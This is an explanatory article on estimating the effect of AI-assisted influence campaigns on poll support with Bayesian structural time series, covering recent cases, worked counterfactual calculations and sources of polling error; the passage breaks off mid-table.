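# Measuring whether coordinated AI-assisted posting moves public opinion with Bayesian structural time series

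## What would it mean for coordinated AI-assisted posting to move public opinion?

Bayesian structural time series (BSTS) is a statistical method for estimating how an intervention changed something that is measured repeatedly, such as a shop's weekly sales or a candidate's support in the polls. An analyst fits a model to data from before the intervention, uses it to predict what would have happened in the following weeks without the intervention, and takes the difference between the prediction and the actual figures as the effect. Marketing analysts use the method to judge advertisements. It is also a natural candidate for the harder task of finding out whether a network of fake accounts, run with the help of AI, has changed voters' opinions.

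Coordinated AI-assisted posting is posting by many accounts under common direction, where AI produces the text, the images or whole personas and the operators hide the direction. A synthetic account is one that presents an invented person and that software runs wholly or partly. A single coordinated effort, with a target, a start and usually an end, is a campaign. (A candidate's own effort to win votes is an election campaign, which is something else.)

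Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) uses a broader category, coordinated inauthentic behaviour, for networks that work together under false identities to mislead people. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, removes these networks for the deception, whatever they post and whether or not AI wrote it. In practice the two categories now overlap almost completely, because Meta found generative AI in every network covered in the report, with uses ranging from simple profile photographs to fully automated production of text and video. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case, the malicious AI swarm, in which AI agents keep persistent identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their wording, adapt to how people respond, and need very little human supervision.

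### Recent cases

In August 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University described leaked internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company. According to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*, the documents show GoLaxy using tools including an open model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek to create personas that tailor their messages to particular audiences. The company allegedly deployed them before Taiwan's 2024 election and against critics of Hong Kong's 2020 national security law. It had also compiled profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress. GoLaxy denies the claims, and Axios could not verify the documents. Even if they are accurate, they are mostly evidence of capability, since compiling profiles does not show that the company posted anything based on them or persuaded any voters.

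A year later, *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026), published in The New York Times, reported that Iranian, Chinese and Israeli groups had released hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. The agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with political posts. US officials and researchers called the campaigns crude. The syndicated version, *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), reported that the Iranian accounts, which posed as everyday Americans, had nearly 80,000 followers. Meta describes what looks like the same network as 4 Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts with about 79,400 followers, and says that only some of the content came from AI.

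Sources in the Times investigation traced one of the Israeli campaigns to IntelEye, a Tel Aviv firm whose agents posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu ahead of a national election. IntelEye's co-founder, Maor Sellek, called the work defensive research (The Jerusalem Post, 2026, *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse*). He said that the firm bought 10,000 accounts, that only about 1,000 of them worked, and that the agents had little success in boosting engagement. The effect of a campaign like this is hard to measure because posting in both directions could be large in scale and still leave net support unchanged.

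It can also be hard to tell whether AI-assisted posting is coordinated. *Pundit by Prompt*, a July report from the research firm Graphika (Sadek and Turner, 2026), describes more than 300 channels and accounts that posted AI-made commentary on world affairs. Over 150 of them used a recurring cast of invented pundits, and more than 140 YouTube channels carried deepfakes of real journalists, academics and business leaders. They drew views and subscribers. But Sadek and Turner could not identify the operators or confirm that the accounts were linked, and they suspect that some exist only to earn money from views. The shared faces and video templates suggest common direction but don't prove it, so this may not be a campaign.

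### From a post to a poll answer

A post can change a poll result only if enough people see it, think differently about the candidate because of it, and give pollsters a different answer than they otherwise would have. Most public reporting focuses on accounts, posts and followers, near the start of this chain, because investigators can count them.

A coordinated campaign can fail at the first step, which is getting real people's attention. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an operation that the company traced to a French advertising agency. The operation published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fabricated news sites, and used more than 250 fake X accounts to comment on them. Its output alone would have made it look formidable, but most of the content that investigators identified drew little observable engagement from real people.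 It might have done better with time, since Anthropic shut it out early.

View counts are not much more reliable. Anthropic also found a commercial platform, aimed at Malaysian politics, that ran about a thousand fake accounts. Its dashboard let users set the number of artificial views for each target, and one request was for a million views on the prime minister's account. Genuine views can also be concentrated among very few people. Schroeder and colleagues note that in the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter operation, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout.

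Even if the views are real and well spread, the viewers may already agree with the posts. Someone who chooses to follow an anti-Republican meme account probably already had a low opinion of Republicans. Where posts do change minds, the effect is smaller when measured across the whole electorate. If posts reach one voter in ten and change the voting intention of one in fifty of those, support moves by 0.2 percentage points. One in fifty would be a high conversion rate for memes, yet the resulting shift is far smaller than the sampling error of an ordinary poll. Some of the converts may also have returned to their earlier view before they are polled.

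A weak early link does not rule out an effect, though, because a claim can spread by other routes. On 20 October 2026, a likely AI-generated video appeared online that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Texas, of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated falsehoods from it, as Jessica Brandt describes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. A voter could have heard the accusation from a chatbot without seeing the video, and would not be included in a count of its views.

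Evidence about activity has to be kept separate from evidence about persuasion. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) writes that generative AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that their influence on public opinion remains an open question. The political scientist Jacob Shapiro was more sceptical in an October 2025 talk, summarised in CREST's *Disinformation* (2025). Shapiro said that people often overstate the impact of such campaigns, and saw little evidence either of major effects or of language models amplifying propaganda. The point about language models looks dated now that Meta finds generative AI throughout the networks it removes, but those takedowns don't measure effects on opinion, so they give no reason to revise the point about effects.

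### Support, perceived support and conversation

"Moving public opinion" is also ambiguous. A campaign might change whom people support, what they believe everyone else supports, or what they talk about, and it could do any one of these without the others.

Schroeder and colleagues are especially worried about perceived support. They argue that a swarm could create a "synthetic consensus" by posting the same view in many separate communities, in voices that seem independent. People who mistake this for a real majority may then adjust their own opinions to match. A pollster would have to ask respondents what they think other people think to detect the first stage. A standard question about voting intention would not show an effect until people had changed their own minds.

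Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University used conversation as their outcome in work they discuss in a podcast interview, transcribed in Jackson and Hendrix's *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (2026). They followed 11 stories invented by a Russian campaign known as Storm-1516, which usually spread them through social media influencers. The stories accused Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, of corrupt luxury purchases, including a villa in Egypt and a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery for his wife. In the week after a story appeared, it made up an average of about 8% of all talk about Zelenskyy on X. Linvill thinks the campaign aimed to generate this talk, partly because policymakers can mistake what people are discussing for what people believe.

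That is a large effect on conversation, but we can infer very little from it about support. Linvill and Warren counted posts that contained Zelenskyy's name and a telltale word such as "yacht", so a post ridiculing the yacht story counted the same as one that presented it as true.

Support, as measured by polls, is the outcome that decides elections and the one that matters when asking whether BSTS can detect a campaign's effect. Some operators evidently want to know about it too. Meta found that a Russian network promoting the presidential envoy Kirill Dmitriev in the United States was also distributing surveys to measure whether Americans viewed him positively.

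### The effect as a difference

The effect of a campaign on support in a given week is a subtraction:

effect = support observed that week − support that week had the campaign not taken place

The effect of a coordinated AI-assisted posting campaign in a given week is the difference between actual public opinion and the counterfactual, which is what opinion would have been that week without the campaign. Polls measure actual opinion, with some error. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, because the campaign took place, so every estimate of the effect requires estimating the counterfactual too. The weeks before the campaign starts are the pre-period, and the weeks after are the post-period. Averaging the weekly differences over the post-period gives a single figure, in percentage points.

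The counterfactual for the Zelenskyy stories was easy to estimate. Warren explains that in the weeks before the yacht story appeared, the share of Zelenskyy posts containing the word "yacht" was basically zero, and without the story it would presumably have stayed there. The counterfactual for a candidate's support is harder to estimate because support is never zero, is seldom stable, and tends to change just when campaigns happen.

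Statisticians call this last difficulty confounding. A third factor influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, so the two move together even if neither affects the other. An election is the obvious third factor here. Meta reports that Doppelganger, a long-running Russian operation, stopped posting in late January 2026 and resumed in March, now targeting Hungary ahead of the election there. Another Russian network renamed its dormant Hungarian pages all at once just before it began. The fake Talarico video came out the day after early voting opened in Texas. In such weeks candidates advertise and attack each other, journalists investigate, and undecided voters make up their minds, so a shift in the Texas polls after 20 October would have had many possible causes. Operators may also use polls to target whoever is rising, and a candidate at a peak will often lose support without any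 interference.

Concurrent events can cause the same error. If a scandal or an economic shock independently moves opinion during the post-period, a simple comparison of polls before and after will attribute its effect to the campaign.

### An invented example

Suppose a candidate for governor averages 48% in the polls in the four weeks before a network of synthetic accounts starts attacking her, and 45% in the four weeks after. A before-and-after comparison shows a three-point loss, but petrol prices also jump that month, and voters across the country blame her party. In the neighbouring state, where the accounts post nothing, her party's candidate falls from 50% to 48%.

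The neighbour's support can serve as a control series, a series that moved with the outcome before the campaign and that the analyst assumes the campaign did not affect. If the two candidates' support had always risen and fallen together, point for point, the targeted candidate would have lost two points even without the campaign.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted candidate, observed | 48% | 45% | −3 |
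| Neighbouring candidate (control series) | 50% | 48% | −2 |
| Targeted candidate, counterfactual | 48% | 46% | −2 |
| Estimated effect of the campaign | | 45 − 46 | −1 |

If the polls were exact, petrol would account for two of the three lost points and the campaign for one, but polls always contain some error. The same reasoning can reveal an effect that a before-and-after comparison would miss. If the party had gained two points everywhere else while the targeted candidate stayed at 48%, the campaign would have lowered her support by two points even though her polling never fell.

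The estimated effect depends on how the two series relate. Suppose that in the past the targeted candidate's support had moved by 1.5 points for every point of movement in the neighboring series. A two-point fall in the neighboring series would then predict a three-point fall for the candidate, so if the candidate's support did fall three points, the estimated effect would be zero. The analyst has to estimate that ratio from data collected before the posting began. BSTS is one way to do this, and it also estimates the candidate's own underlying drift and the uncertainty in both.

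Some errors cannot be fixed with more pre-period data. If a newspaper reveals in the second week that the targeted candidate hid a large debt, the control series from the neighbouring state will not change, and the analyst will wrongly attribute her lost support to the synthetic accounts. The campaign can also affect the control series itself, which is called spillover. This could happen if the accounts attacked the whole party and voters in the neighbouring state saw the posts too. Suppose spillover caused one of the two points that the neighbouring candidate lost. Without the posts, the neighbouring candidate would have fallen only to 49% and the targeted candidate, moving point for point, only to 47%. The campaign would then have reduced her support by two points, twice the effect shown in the table.

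## How does the method predict what would have happened without the campaign?

In the example of the two governors' races, the polls were exact and the analyst knew how closely the two candidates' support moved together. A real analyst has to estimate both the levels of support and the relationship between them from noisy data. Brodersen, Gallusser and colleagues (2015) describe a way to do this in *Inferring Causal Impact Using Bayesian Structural Time-Series Models*. They developed it at Google to measure the effects of advertising, and Google distributes it as CausalImpact, a free package for the statistical programming language R.

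The method draws on the outcome's own past, control series, and prior knowledge, such as how fast support for a candidate usually drifts. It is Bayesian, so the analyst starts with a probability distribution for every unknown quantity (the prior) and uses the data to update it (giving the posterior). This produces a range of plausible counterfactuals, some more probable than others.

Suppose a candidate for governor has support close to 50%. Every week, a polling firm asks a new random sample of 1,000 voters whether they back her. The firm has published 104 weekly polls when a network of synthetic accounts starts attacking her, and it publishes 8 more while the attacks continue.

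### Support as a drifting level

If her true support is 50%, a poll of 1,000 people has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points. A rise from 50% to 52% between two polls could therefore be a real gain or pure chance. Jackman (2005), in *Pooling the Polls Over an Election Campaign*, dealt with this problem in Australia's 2004 federal election by treating each poll as a noisy reading of an underlying level of support, which moves a little at random every day. The simplest BSTS model, the local level model, rests on the same idea:

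yₜ = μₜ + εₜ

μₜ₊₁ = μₜ + ηₜ

Here yₜ is the poll result in week t, μₜ is true support, εₜ is the poll's error and ηₜ is the change in true support from week t to the next. Both ε and η come from normal distributions centred on zero.

*Fitting Bayesian structural time series with the bsts R package* (Scott, 2017) explains the model as a compromise between two extremes. If support never moved, the best forecast of the next poll would be the average of all the polls so far. If polls had no error, the best forecast would be the latest poll. When support moves and polls err, the best forecast is a weighted average in which a poll's weight shrinks by a constant factor each week. The more support moves relative to the polling error, the faster the weights shrink.

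Published poll-tracking models differ widely on the size of the drift. Mark the Ballot's *Bayesian Aggregation*, which tracks Australian polls, sets the typical daily step at 0.1 points. Because independent steps partly cancel, their combined size grows with the square root of time, so 0.1 points a day becomes about 0.26 points a week. 50+1's *Making polling averages react to campaign events* (2026) describes an American model with a usual scale of about 0.3 points a day and more frequent large jumps. Those steps alone would typically move the line about 1.1 points a week, but 50+1 also pulls it towards a moving average of the polls, which reduces the movement.

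Suppose the weekly step in the invented candidate's support has a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The latest poll then gets 27% of the weight in the forecast, the poll before it 20%, and the one before that 14%. Polls from a year earlier have almost no influence on the estimate of her current support, but they still help show how much her support tends to move.

### Trend, season and controls

The local level model belongs to a large family. Brodersen and colleagues write every member of it as a pair of equations:

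yₜ = Zₜ′αₜ + εₜ (the observation equation)

αₜ₊₁ = Tₜαₜ + Rₜηₜ (the state equation)

The state, αₜ, is a list of all the hidden quantities in week t. Zₜ specifies how they combine into the expected poll result, Tₜ specifies how they carry over into the next week, and Rₜ specifies which of them receive random shocks. In the local level model, the list has a single entry, μₜ, and Z, T and R all equal 1. An analyst can include a trend or a seasonal pattern by adding entries to the list, and the components' contributions add up.

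A local linear trend gives the level a slope, δₜ, which also drifts:

μₜ₊₁ = μₜ + δₜ + ηₜ

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + ζₜ

where ζₜ is the random change in the slope. This is a risky choice for polls. If the candidate had gained two points in the month before the attacks began, the model could project another half point a week, or four points by week 8. Support that had merely levelled off would then look like support that the accounts had destroyed. The uncertainty also grows very fast. When Scott used a local linear trend to forecast the S&P 500 share index 360 days ahead, the forecast included a small chance that the index would fall close to zero. A milder version pulls the slope back towards a long-run average, and it gave Scott far more plausible ranges.

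Seasonal components capture patterns that repeat, such as the rise and fall of website visits with the day of the week. The seasonal effects have to sum to about zero over a full cycle, so in a model with four seasons the expected effect of winter is minus the sum of the effects of spring, summer and autumn. A poll taken once a week has no day-of-the-week pattern to remove. Elections also have a cycle, but it usually lasts several years, and a model cannot learn a four-year cycle from 104 weeks of data.

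The component that matters most for estimating an effect is a regression on control series:

β₁x₁ₜ + β₂x₂ₜ + … + βⱼxⱼₜ

Each x is the value of one control in week t, such as support for the candidate's party in another state, and each β is how much her support changes when that control changes by one unit. The ratio of 1.5 in the earlier example was one of these coefficients. With the regression included, the local level represents only the part of her support that the controls don't explain. The model uses each control's value from the same week as the outcome, so if voters in another state tend to react a week later, the analyst has to know that and shift that state's series.

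The coefficients can be fixed, or each can follow its own random walk. Drifting coefficients suit a relationship that changes over time, such as when a candidate's support gradually comes to depend less on the party's national standing. But a drifting coefficient and a drifting level can often explain the same movement, and the two are hard to tell apart in a short series of noisy polls. *An R package for causal inference using Bayesian structural time-series models* (Brodersen and Hauser, 2025) calls fixed coefficients the safer option in that situation. CausalImpact's default model has fixed coefficients and a local level, with no slope or seasonal pattern.

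The analyst also needs a prior for the size of each kind of random movement. It consists of a guess at the variance and a weight, which is the number of observations the guess is worth. CausalImpact's default guess is that the level's typical step is 1% of the outcome's pre-period standard deviation, and Brodersen gives that guess the weight of 32 observations in the package's source code. If the candidate's 104 polls had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the default step would be 0.025 points a week, one twentieth of her actual drift. The guide recommends the default for stable series and suggests 10% when in doubt. The choice matters because a model that allows for almost no drift tends to treat ordinary drift as an effect. In simulations in *Multilevel non-linear interrupted time series analysis* (2025), the default produced intervals that were far too narrow.

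### Choosing among many controls

An analyst might have ten candidate controls, the party's poll ratings in ten states where the accounts posted nothing. Estimating all ten coefficients freely from 104 noisy polls would fit some of the noise and lead to poor predictions. If the analyst instead picked the two or three best-looking states by eye, critics could say they were chosen to get the desired answer.

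Brodersen and colleagues use a spike-and-slab prior instead. It gives every coefficient some probability of being exactly zero, which is the spike, and otherwise draws it from a wide bell curve centred on zero, which is the slab. The analyst sets the probabilities by deciding how many controls the model is likely to need:

probability that a control is included = expected model size / number of candidates

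By default, CausalImpact sets the expected number of predictors in the model to 3, so each of the ten states starts with a 30% chance of inclusion. With thirty candidates, each would start with a 10% chance and the expected number would still be 3, so a long list of candidates does not automatically make the model too large. An analyst with strong reasons to include or exclude a series can set its probability to 1 or 0.

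The data then change these probabilities. In a real example from Scott, the outcome is weekly US claims for unemployment benefit and the candidates are the volumes of various Google searches. With an expected model size of one, searches for "unemployment office" had a high probability of inclusion. Raising the expected size to five added only one other search with a high probability, "Idaho unemployment", and did not make the predictions more accurate.

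The method draws thousands of possible models from the posterior, each with its own set of controls and coefficients, and uses all of them to simulate counterfactuals. A state that appears as a control in 40% of the draws influences 40% of the simulated counterfactuals. If two sets of controls fit the pre-period equally well but imply different counterfactuals, the final interval reflects that difference. An analyst who selected one set and discarded the other would report an unjustifiably narrower interval.

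Averaging in this way protects against a bad choice of series only if the list contains good ones. The inclusion probabilities depend only on how well each series tracked the candidate before the attacks, so a state where voters also saw the fake accounts' posts could have an excellent record up to week 104 and be useless for prediction from week 105.

The default also includes a guess that the controls explain 80% of the variation in the outcome, and gives that guess the weight of 50 observations. This is too optimistic for this candidate, though it may suit sales figures. Her polls have a variance of about 6.25 (2.5 squared), and sampling error accounts for 2.5 of that 6.25, so even perfect controls could explain only 60% of the variation.

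### From the model to an effect

The calculation has three steps. The first is to fit the model to the pre-period. No simple formula gives the posterior for the whole model, so the computer uses a Gibbs sampler, which alternates between two easier tasks. It draws a plausible history of the hidden states given the current variances and coefficients, then draws new variances and coefficients given that history. After many rounds, the draws represent the range of values compatible with the prior and the 104 polls. CausalImpact makes 1,000 draws by default.

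In the second step, the computer uses each draw to simulate one possible future. It starts from that draw's estimate of support in week 104 and runs the model forward for eight weeks, adding random steps and random polling errors. It also uses the actual values of the controls in those weeks. If petrol prices jump in week 106 and the party loses support in every state, the fall in the controls lowers the predicted support for the targeted candidate. The prediction doesn't use her own polls from the post-period, because they would include any effect of the accounts.

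In the third step, the computer subtracts the simulated poll from the actual one for every draw and every week. With 1,000 draws, this gives 1,000 estimates of the effect in week 105. The middle 95% of them form the credible interval.

### One prediction by hand

A simplified version of the invented case can be worked out by hand. It leaves out the controls for now and assumes that the analyst knows both variances, 2.5 for the polling error (1.58 squared) and 0.25 for the weekly drift (0.5 squared). Koopman's lecture slides, *Local Level Model* (2016), give the formulas for updating the estimate of the level with each new poll, a procedure called the Kalman filter.

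Suppose the estimated level just before the week 104 poll is 50.0%, with a variance of 0.93, and the poll result is 52%.

- The poll is 52 − 50 = 2 points above the prediction.
- The share of this surprise that the model treats as real movement is 0.93 / (0.93 + 2.5) = 0.27.
- The new estimate of her support is 50 + 0.27 × 2 = 50.5%.
- The variance of the new estimate is 0.27 × 2.5 = 0.68.
- By the following week support will have taken another random step, so the variance rises to 0.68 + 0.25 = 0.93.

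The last number matches the first because, after two years of weekly polls, each new poll removes as much uncertainty as a week of drift adds.

The prediction for week 105 is therefore 50.5%. The poll will also contain error, so the variance of the predicted poll result is 0.93 + 2.5 = 3.43. The standard deviation is 1.85 points, and the 95% interval runs from 46.9% to 54.2%. If she is at 48% in the first poll after the attacks begin, the estimated effect is −2.5 points, with an interval from −6.2 to +1.1, so a single week of polling cannot distinguish a serious loss from no loss.

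Without controls, the central prediction stays at 50.5% for all eight weeks, but the interval around it widens. Nothing corrects the simulated paths after the pre-period ends, so each week adds 0.25 to the variance.

| Weeks since the start | 95% range for true support | 95% range for one poll |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±1.9 points | ±3.6 points |
| 4 | ±2.5 points | ±4.0 points |
| 8 | ±3.2 points | ±4.5 points |

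Averaging the eight weeks reduces the uncertainty, but less than it would if the weeks were independent. If the eight polls average 48.5%, the average effect is −2.0 points, with an interval from −4.7 to +0.6. Treating the weeks as independent measurements would shrink the margin from ±2.6 points to ±1.4, and the result would look like clear proof of an effect. But if her support would have drifted down a point in week 106 anyway, it would probably still have been lower in week 107 and the weeks after that. BSTS allows for this by averaging within each simulated path before it compares the paths. The sampling error of the eight new polls accounts for less than a fifth of the variance behind the ±2.6, and the rest is uncertainty about where her support stood at the start and where it would have gone without the campaign.

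A good control reduces that uncertainty. Suppose that her party's average rating in other states accounts for half the variance of her weekly drift, with a coefficient of 0.8. Suppose also that over the eight weeks this rating averages one point below its value in week 104. If her starting level is again 50.5%, the average prediction falls by 0.8 points to 49.7%. The control accounts for part of the apparent effect, so the estimate shrinks to −1.2 points, with an interval from −3.4 to +0.9. The margin narrows from ±2.6 to ±2.2. These margins are slightly too narrow, because the arithmetic treats the variances, the coefficient and the control as exactly known. The full method allows for uncertainty in the variances and the coefficient, but it still treats the recorded values of the control as exact.

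### Averages and running totals

CausalImpact's standard plot has three panels, showing the outcome with its counterfactual, the effect at each point in time, and the cumulative effect. The cumulative panel makes sense for advertising because visits and sales add up over time. If an ad brings in 100 extra visitors a day for a week, it has brought in 700 extra visitors.

Support for a candidate is a stock, a quantity that has a value at each moment. If the accounts keep her support two points lower for eight weeks, the weekly effects add up to −16 points, but that sum has no useful meaning because her support was never more than two points lower. For stocks, Brodersen and colleagues recommend the running average of the effect, which here would be −2 points. Brodersen and Hauser's guide shows how to leave the cumulative panel out of the plot.

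The running average depends on when the analyst stops. If an attack lowers the candidate's support by three points for two weeks and then has no further effect, the average effect is −3 points after two weeks and −0.75 after eight. Both figures are correct, so an analyst who sees the weekly results before choosing the length of the post-period can pick the more dramatic one. It is better to fix the length in advance and to report the weekly effects too.

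### Simpler ways to use controls

The calculation for the two governors' races was a difference-in-differences, which subtracted the neighbour's change from the targeted candidate's. Difference-in-differences in effect fixes the coefficient on the control at one, and the classic version compares only the periods before and after. Brodersen and colleagues object that this comparison hides how an effect develops over time. They add that analysts who apply difference-in-differences to time series often treat successive observations as independent, which makes the intervals too narrow for the same reason as in the eight-week average above.

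Researchers have used synthetic control thousands of times, according to *Synthetic Control Misconceptions* (2026). The method replaces the single neighbour with a weighted average of several. Suppose one state's candidate polls at 46% and another's at 54% before the attacks. If each has a weight of one half, the synthetic candidate polls at 50%. If the two later poll at 44% and 53%, the counterfactual is 48.5%. The analyst chooses the weights so that the synthetic candidate matches the targeted candidate as closely as possible before the attacks, but in the standard version no weight can be negative and the weights must sum to one.

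These restrictions make a synthetic control easy to interpret and prevent wild extrapolation, but they also exclude useful information. A weighted average of other candidates cannot match a candidate who polls above all of them, and it cannot use a series that moves in the opposite direction, such as the rival party's support in other states. BSTS can handle both cases, and it can also use series in other units, such as the price of petrol. Brodersen and colleagues describe this kind of synthetic control as a special case of their model, without trends or seasons and with restricted coefficients.

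For a single state with weekly polls, the main advantage of BSTS is that it models drift explicitly and includes it in the interval. However, it requires more assumptions, and the default prior shows that some of them can be badly wrong for polls. The deeper problem is that an analyst using any of the three methods would still attribute the damage from the hidden debt in the earlier example to the fake accounts. *Exchangeable Gaussian Processes for Staggered-Adoption Policy Evaluation* (2026) notes that such approaches all learn a structure from the data before the intervention and use it to fill in the missing counterfactual.

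### The test on a Google advertisement

Brodersen and colleagues tried BSTS on a case with a known answer. One of Google's advertisers in the United States had run search ads for six weeks in 95 of 190 market areas. The experimenters had ranked the areas by sales, paired them, and randomly chose which area in each pair would get the ads. The outcome was the total number of clicks on ads and ordinary links that led from Google's results page to the advertiser's website. Counting only clicks on ads would have exaggerated the benefit, because some people who clicked on an ad would otherwise have clicked on the ordinary link.

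A conventional comparison of the two groups of areas gave an estimate of 84,700 extra clicks. For the BSTS analysis, Brodersen and colleagues combined the 95 treated areas into one region. They first used the untreated areas as controls. They then replaced these controls with the volume of Google searches related to the advertiser's industry, as an analyst without an experiment would have to. Finally, they ran the search-based analysis on the untreated areas, where the ads should have had no effect.

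| Analysis | Control series | Extra clicks | Lift, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional analysis of the experiment | Untreated areas | 84,700 | 19% to 22% |
| BSTS, treated areas | Untreated areas | 88,400 | 22% (13% to 30%) |
| BSTS, treated areas | Industry searches | 85,900 | 21% (12% to 30%) |
| BSTS, untreated areas | Industry searches | | 2% (−6% to 10%) |

The search-based estimate came impressively close to the experimental one, within about 1%, but its interval runs from 12% to 30%, so a match that close was partly luck. The experiment's interval is about six times narrower. BSTS intervals are wider partly because they cover the unpredictable movement of the counterfactual series itself, which an analyst without an experiment cannot avoid. Brodersen and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that the method "effectively obviated the need for the original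 randomised experiment".

The analysis based on industry searches also failed to predict a jump in clicks on the advertiser's site in the second week before the ads began, apparently because the cause was specific to this advertiser. The jump occurred in both treated and untreated areas, and the analysis that used untreated areas as controls did predict it. The error did little harm in the pre-period, but if the jump had come during the six weeks of advertising, the search-based analysis would have counted it as an effect of the ads.

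This case was unusually easy for several reasons. The advertiser planned the start of the ads, so the analysts knew the exact date. The ads ran in randomly chosen areas, whereas someone who runs fake accounts picks a target for a reason, often because a close election is coming. The outcome was also a complete daily count of clicks, which has no sampling error. The increase of 88,400 clicks was 22%, which implies a baseline of about 400,000. The eight polls in the invented case are samples, with 8,000 interviews altogether.

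The effect was also very large by political standards. For a candidate at 50%, a 22% change would be 11 points. A one-point loss, which could easily decide a close race, would be a 2% change. BSTS estimated a lift of that size in the areas where no ads ran, with an interval extending eight percentage points in either direction.

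## Are opinion polls good enough to serve as the outcome?

Google could count every click in its experiment, but pollsters have to estimate support from the small share of voters who agree to answer questions. Polls can therefore rise or fall even when opinion hasn't changed. An error that affects every poll equally does little harm to a BSTS analysis, but one that changes at about the time the campaign starts can be mistaken for an effect of the campaign.

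### Error beyond sampling

The invented candidate's polls had only sampling error, which is 1.58 points for 1,000 people at 50%. To measure the total error of real polls, Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues (2018), in *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, compared 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of 608 state-level races in the United States with the election results. The typical error (the root mean square) was about 3.5 points, roughly twice what the reported margins imply. Polls for governor had the largest error, 3.9 points against an expected 2.1, and only 74% of their nominal 95% intervals contained the result.

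Much of this error was common to all the polls of a race. In the average race for governor, the polls as a group missed by about 2.3 points, probably because pollsters struggle to reach the same kinds of people and make similar guesses about who will vote. Averaging more polls doesn't remove this shared error. But if every poll puts the candidate 2.3 points too high, the observed and counterfactual figures are too high by the same amount, and subtracting one from the other removes the error.

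Extra scatter from poll to poll does not cancel, and one source of it is weighting. A pollster whose sample has too few young voters gives each young respondent's answer more weight, so the estimate depends heavily on a few people. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found that weighting should raise the standard errors of some leading polls by 30%, although most pollsters report the standard error for a simple random sample. For the invented candidate, this would raise the standard error from 1.58 points to 2.05, as if the firm had interviewed about 590 people. The margin on the eight-week average effect, without controls, would grow from ±2.6 points to ±2.9.

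Doubling every poll's margin of error would be wrong. *Survey Statistics* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, relays a reader's warning that small, carefully drawn random samples tend to have less total error than very large volunteer samples, even though the usual formula gives the large samples a smaller margin.

The scatter among polls can also be suspiciously small. A pollster who gets an odd result just before an election may adjust the weights to bring it closer to other polls, or may not publish it. This is called herding. If polls of 1,000 people keep landing within half a point of each other, some pollsters are probably herding, because chance alone should spread the results more widely. Herding pollsters would report a sudden loss of support late and understate it.

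### House effects

Each pollster also has a consistent bias, called a house effect, which comes from how it reaches people, words its questions and weights the responses. Differences between firms accounted for 41% of the variation among the 66 Australian polls that Jackman analysed. An online poll understated support for the governing Coalition by 5.7 points on average, and Roy Morgan, which mostly interviewed face to face, by 4.9. Galaxy, a telephone pollster, was almost exactly right.

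A steady lean also cancels out, but only if the mix of firms stays the same. The online poll began on 12 September 2004, four weeks before the election, and then came out daily. From that day it would have lowered a simple average of the published polls, when Jackman estimates that the Coalition's real support was close to its peak. An analyst studying a posting campaign that started that week could have found a large and entirely false effect.

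Polling firms also change their methods. *Time-varying house effects in New Zealand political polls* (2017) allows for this by giving Reid Research a second lean that applies only after its change of method. This correction is reliable if the firm announces the change and other firms keep polling throughout. If the only regular pollster changes its method in the week a campaign starts, nobody can tell from its polls how much of a shift came from the campaign and how much from the new method.

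### Changes in who answers

The mix of people who respond to a poll can change from week to week, even when the polling firm keeps its methods the same. In the Pew Research Center's survey, Barack Obama's support fell from 51% in September 2012 to 46% after his poor first debate against Mitt Romney on 3 October. *The Mythical Swing Voter* (Gelman, Goel and colleagues, 2016) reports that the share of respondents in the same surveys who recalled voting for Obama in 2008 also fell five points, from 47% to 42%. The debate is unlikely to have changed how people remembered voting, so Obama voters had probably become less likely to respond.

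"The Mythical Swing Voter" examined whether Obama's fall in the polls after the first 2012 debate came from voters changing their minds or from a change in who answered. It used a panel on Microsoft's Xbox gaming platform, where the same people could answer repeatedly. The panel was 93% male and very young, but it was huge, and its members had stated their party, ideology and past vote when they joined. Adjusting only for demographics and state of residence, as an ordinary poll roughly does, showed Obama dropping six points in the four days after the debate. Also adjusting for party, ideology and past vote reduced the drop to between two and three points. Only 0.5% of the panel switched from Obama to Romney, and 0.2% switched the other way.

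A small change in response rates can produce such a swing. Suppose a candidate has 50% support, and 5% of both her supporters and her opponents normally agree to an interview. If her supporters' response rate drops to 4.5%, her poll rating falls to 47.4% without anyone changing their mind.

This is a serious problem for measuring the effect of hostile posting. Synthetic accounts that spend a month mocking a candidate might dishearten her supporters, who then ignore calls from pollsters but vote for her anyway. BSTS would estimate a loss of support. Researchers could not detect this error from its timing, because the shortage of Democrats in 2012 appeared suddenly and was gone by the third debate, just as a short-lived persuasive effect would be. *Don't believe the bounce* (2016) describes the same pattern that year, when each party's supporters became more willing to answer surveys after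 their own convention.

Weighting by party or past vote can reduce the problem, but it can also hide a real effect. If the posts persuade some Democrats to stop calling themselves Democrats, weighting the sample back to the usual share of Democrats removes part of that effect. Gelman and colleagues avoided this by weighting on answers that panel members gave before the debate.

### Why a polling average is a bad input

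A published polling average is convenient because it provides one number per day. Suppose the invented candidate's true support drops from 50% to 47% in week 105, when the attacks begin, and stays there. The table shows what two common kinds of average would give, leaving out polling error.

| Week | True support | Average of the last four weeks | Five-week average centred on the week |
|---|---|---|---|
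| 103 | 50% | 50% | 49.4% |
| 104 | 50% | 50% | 48.8% |
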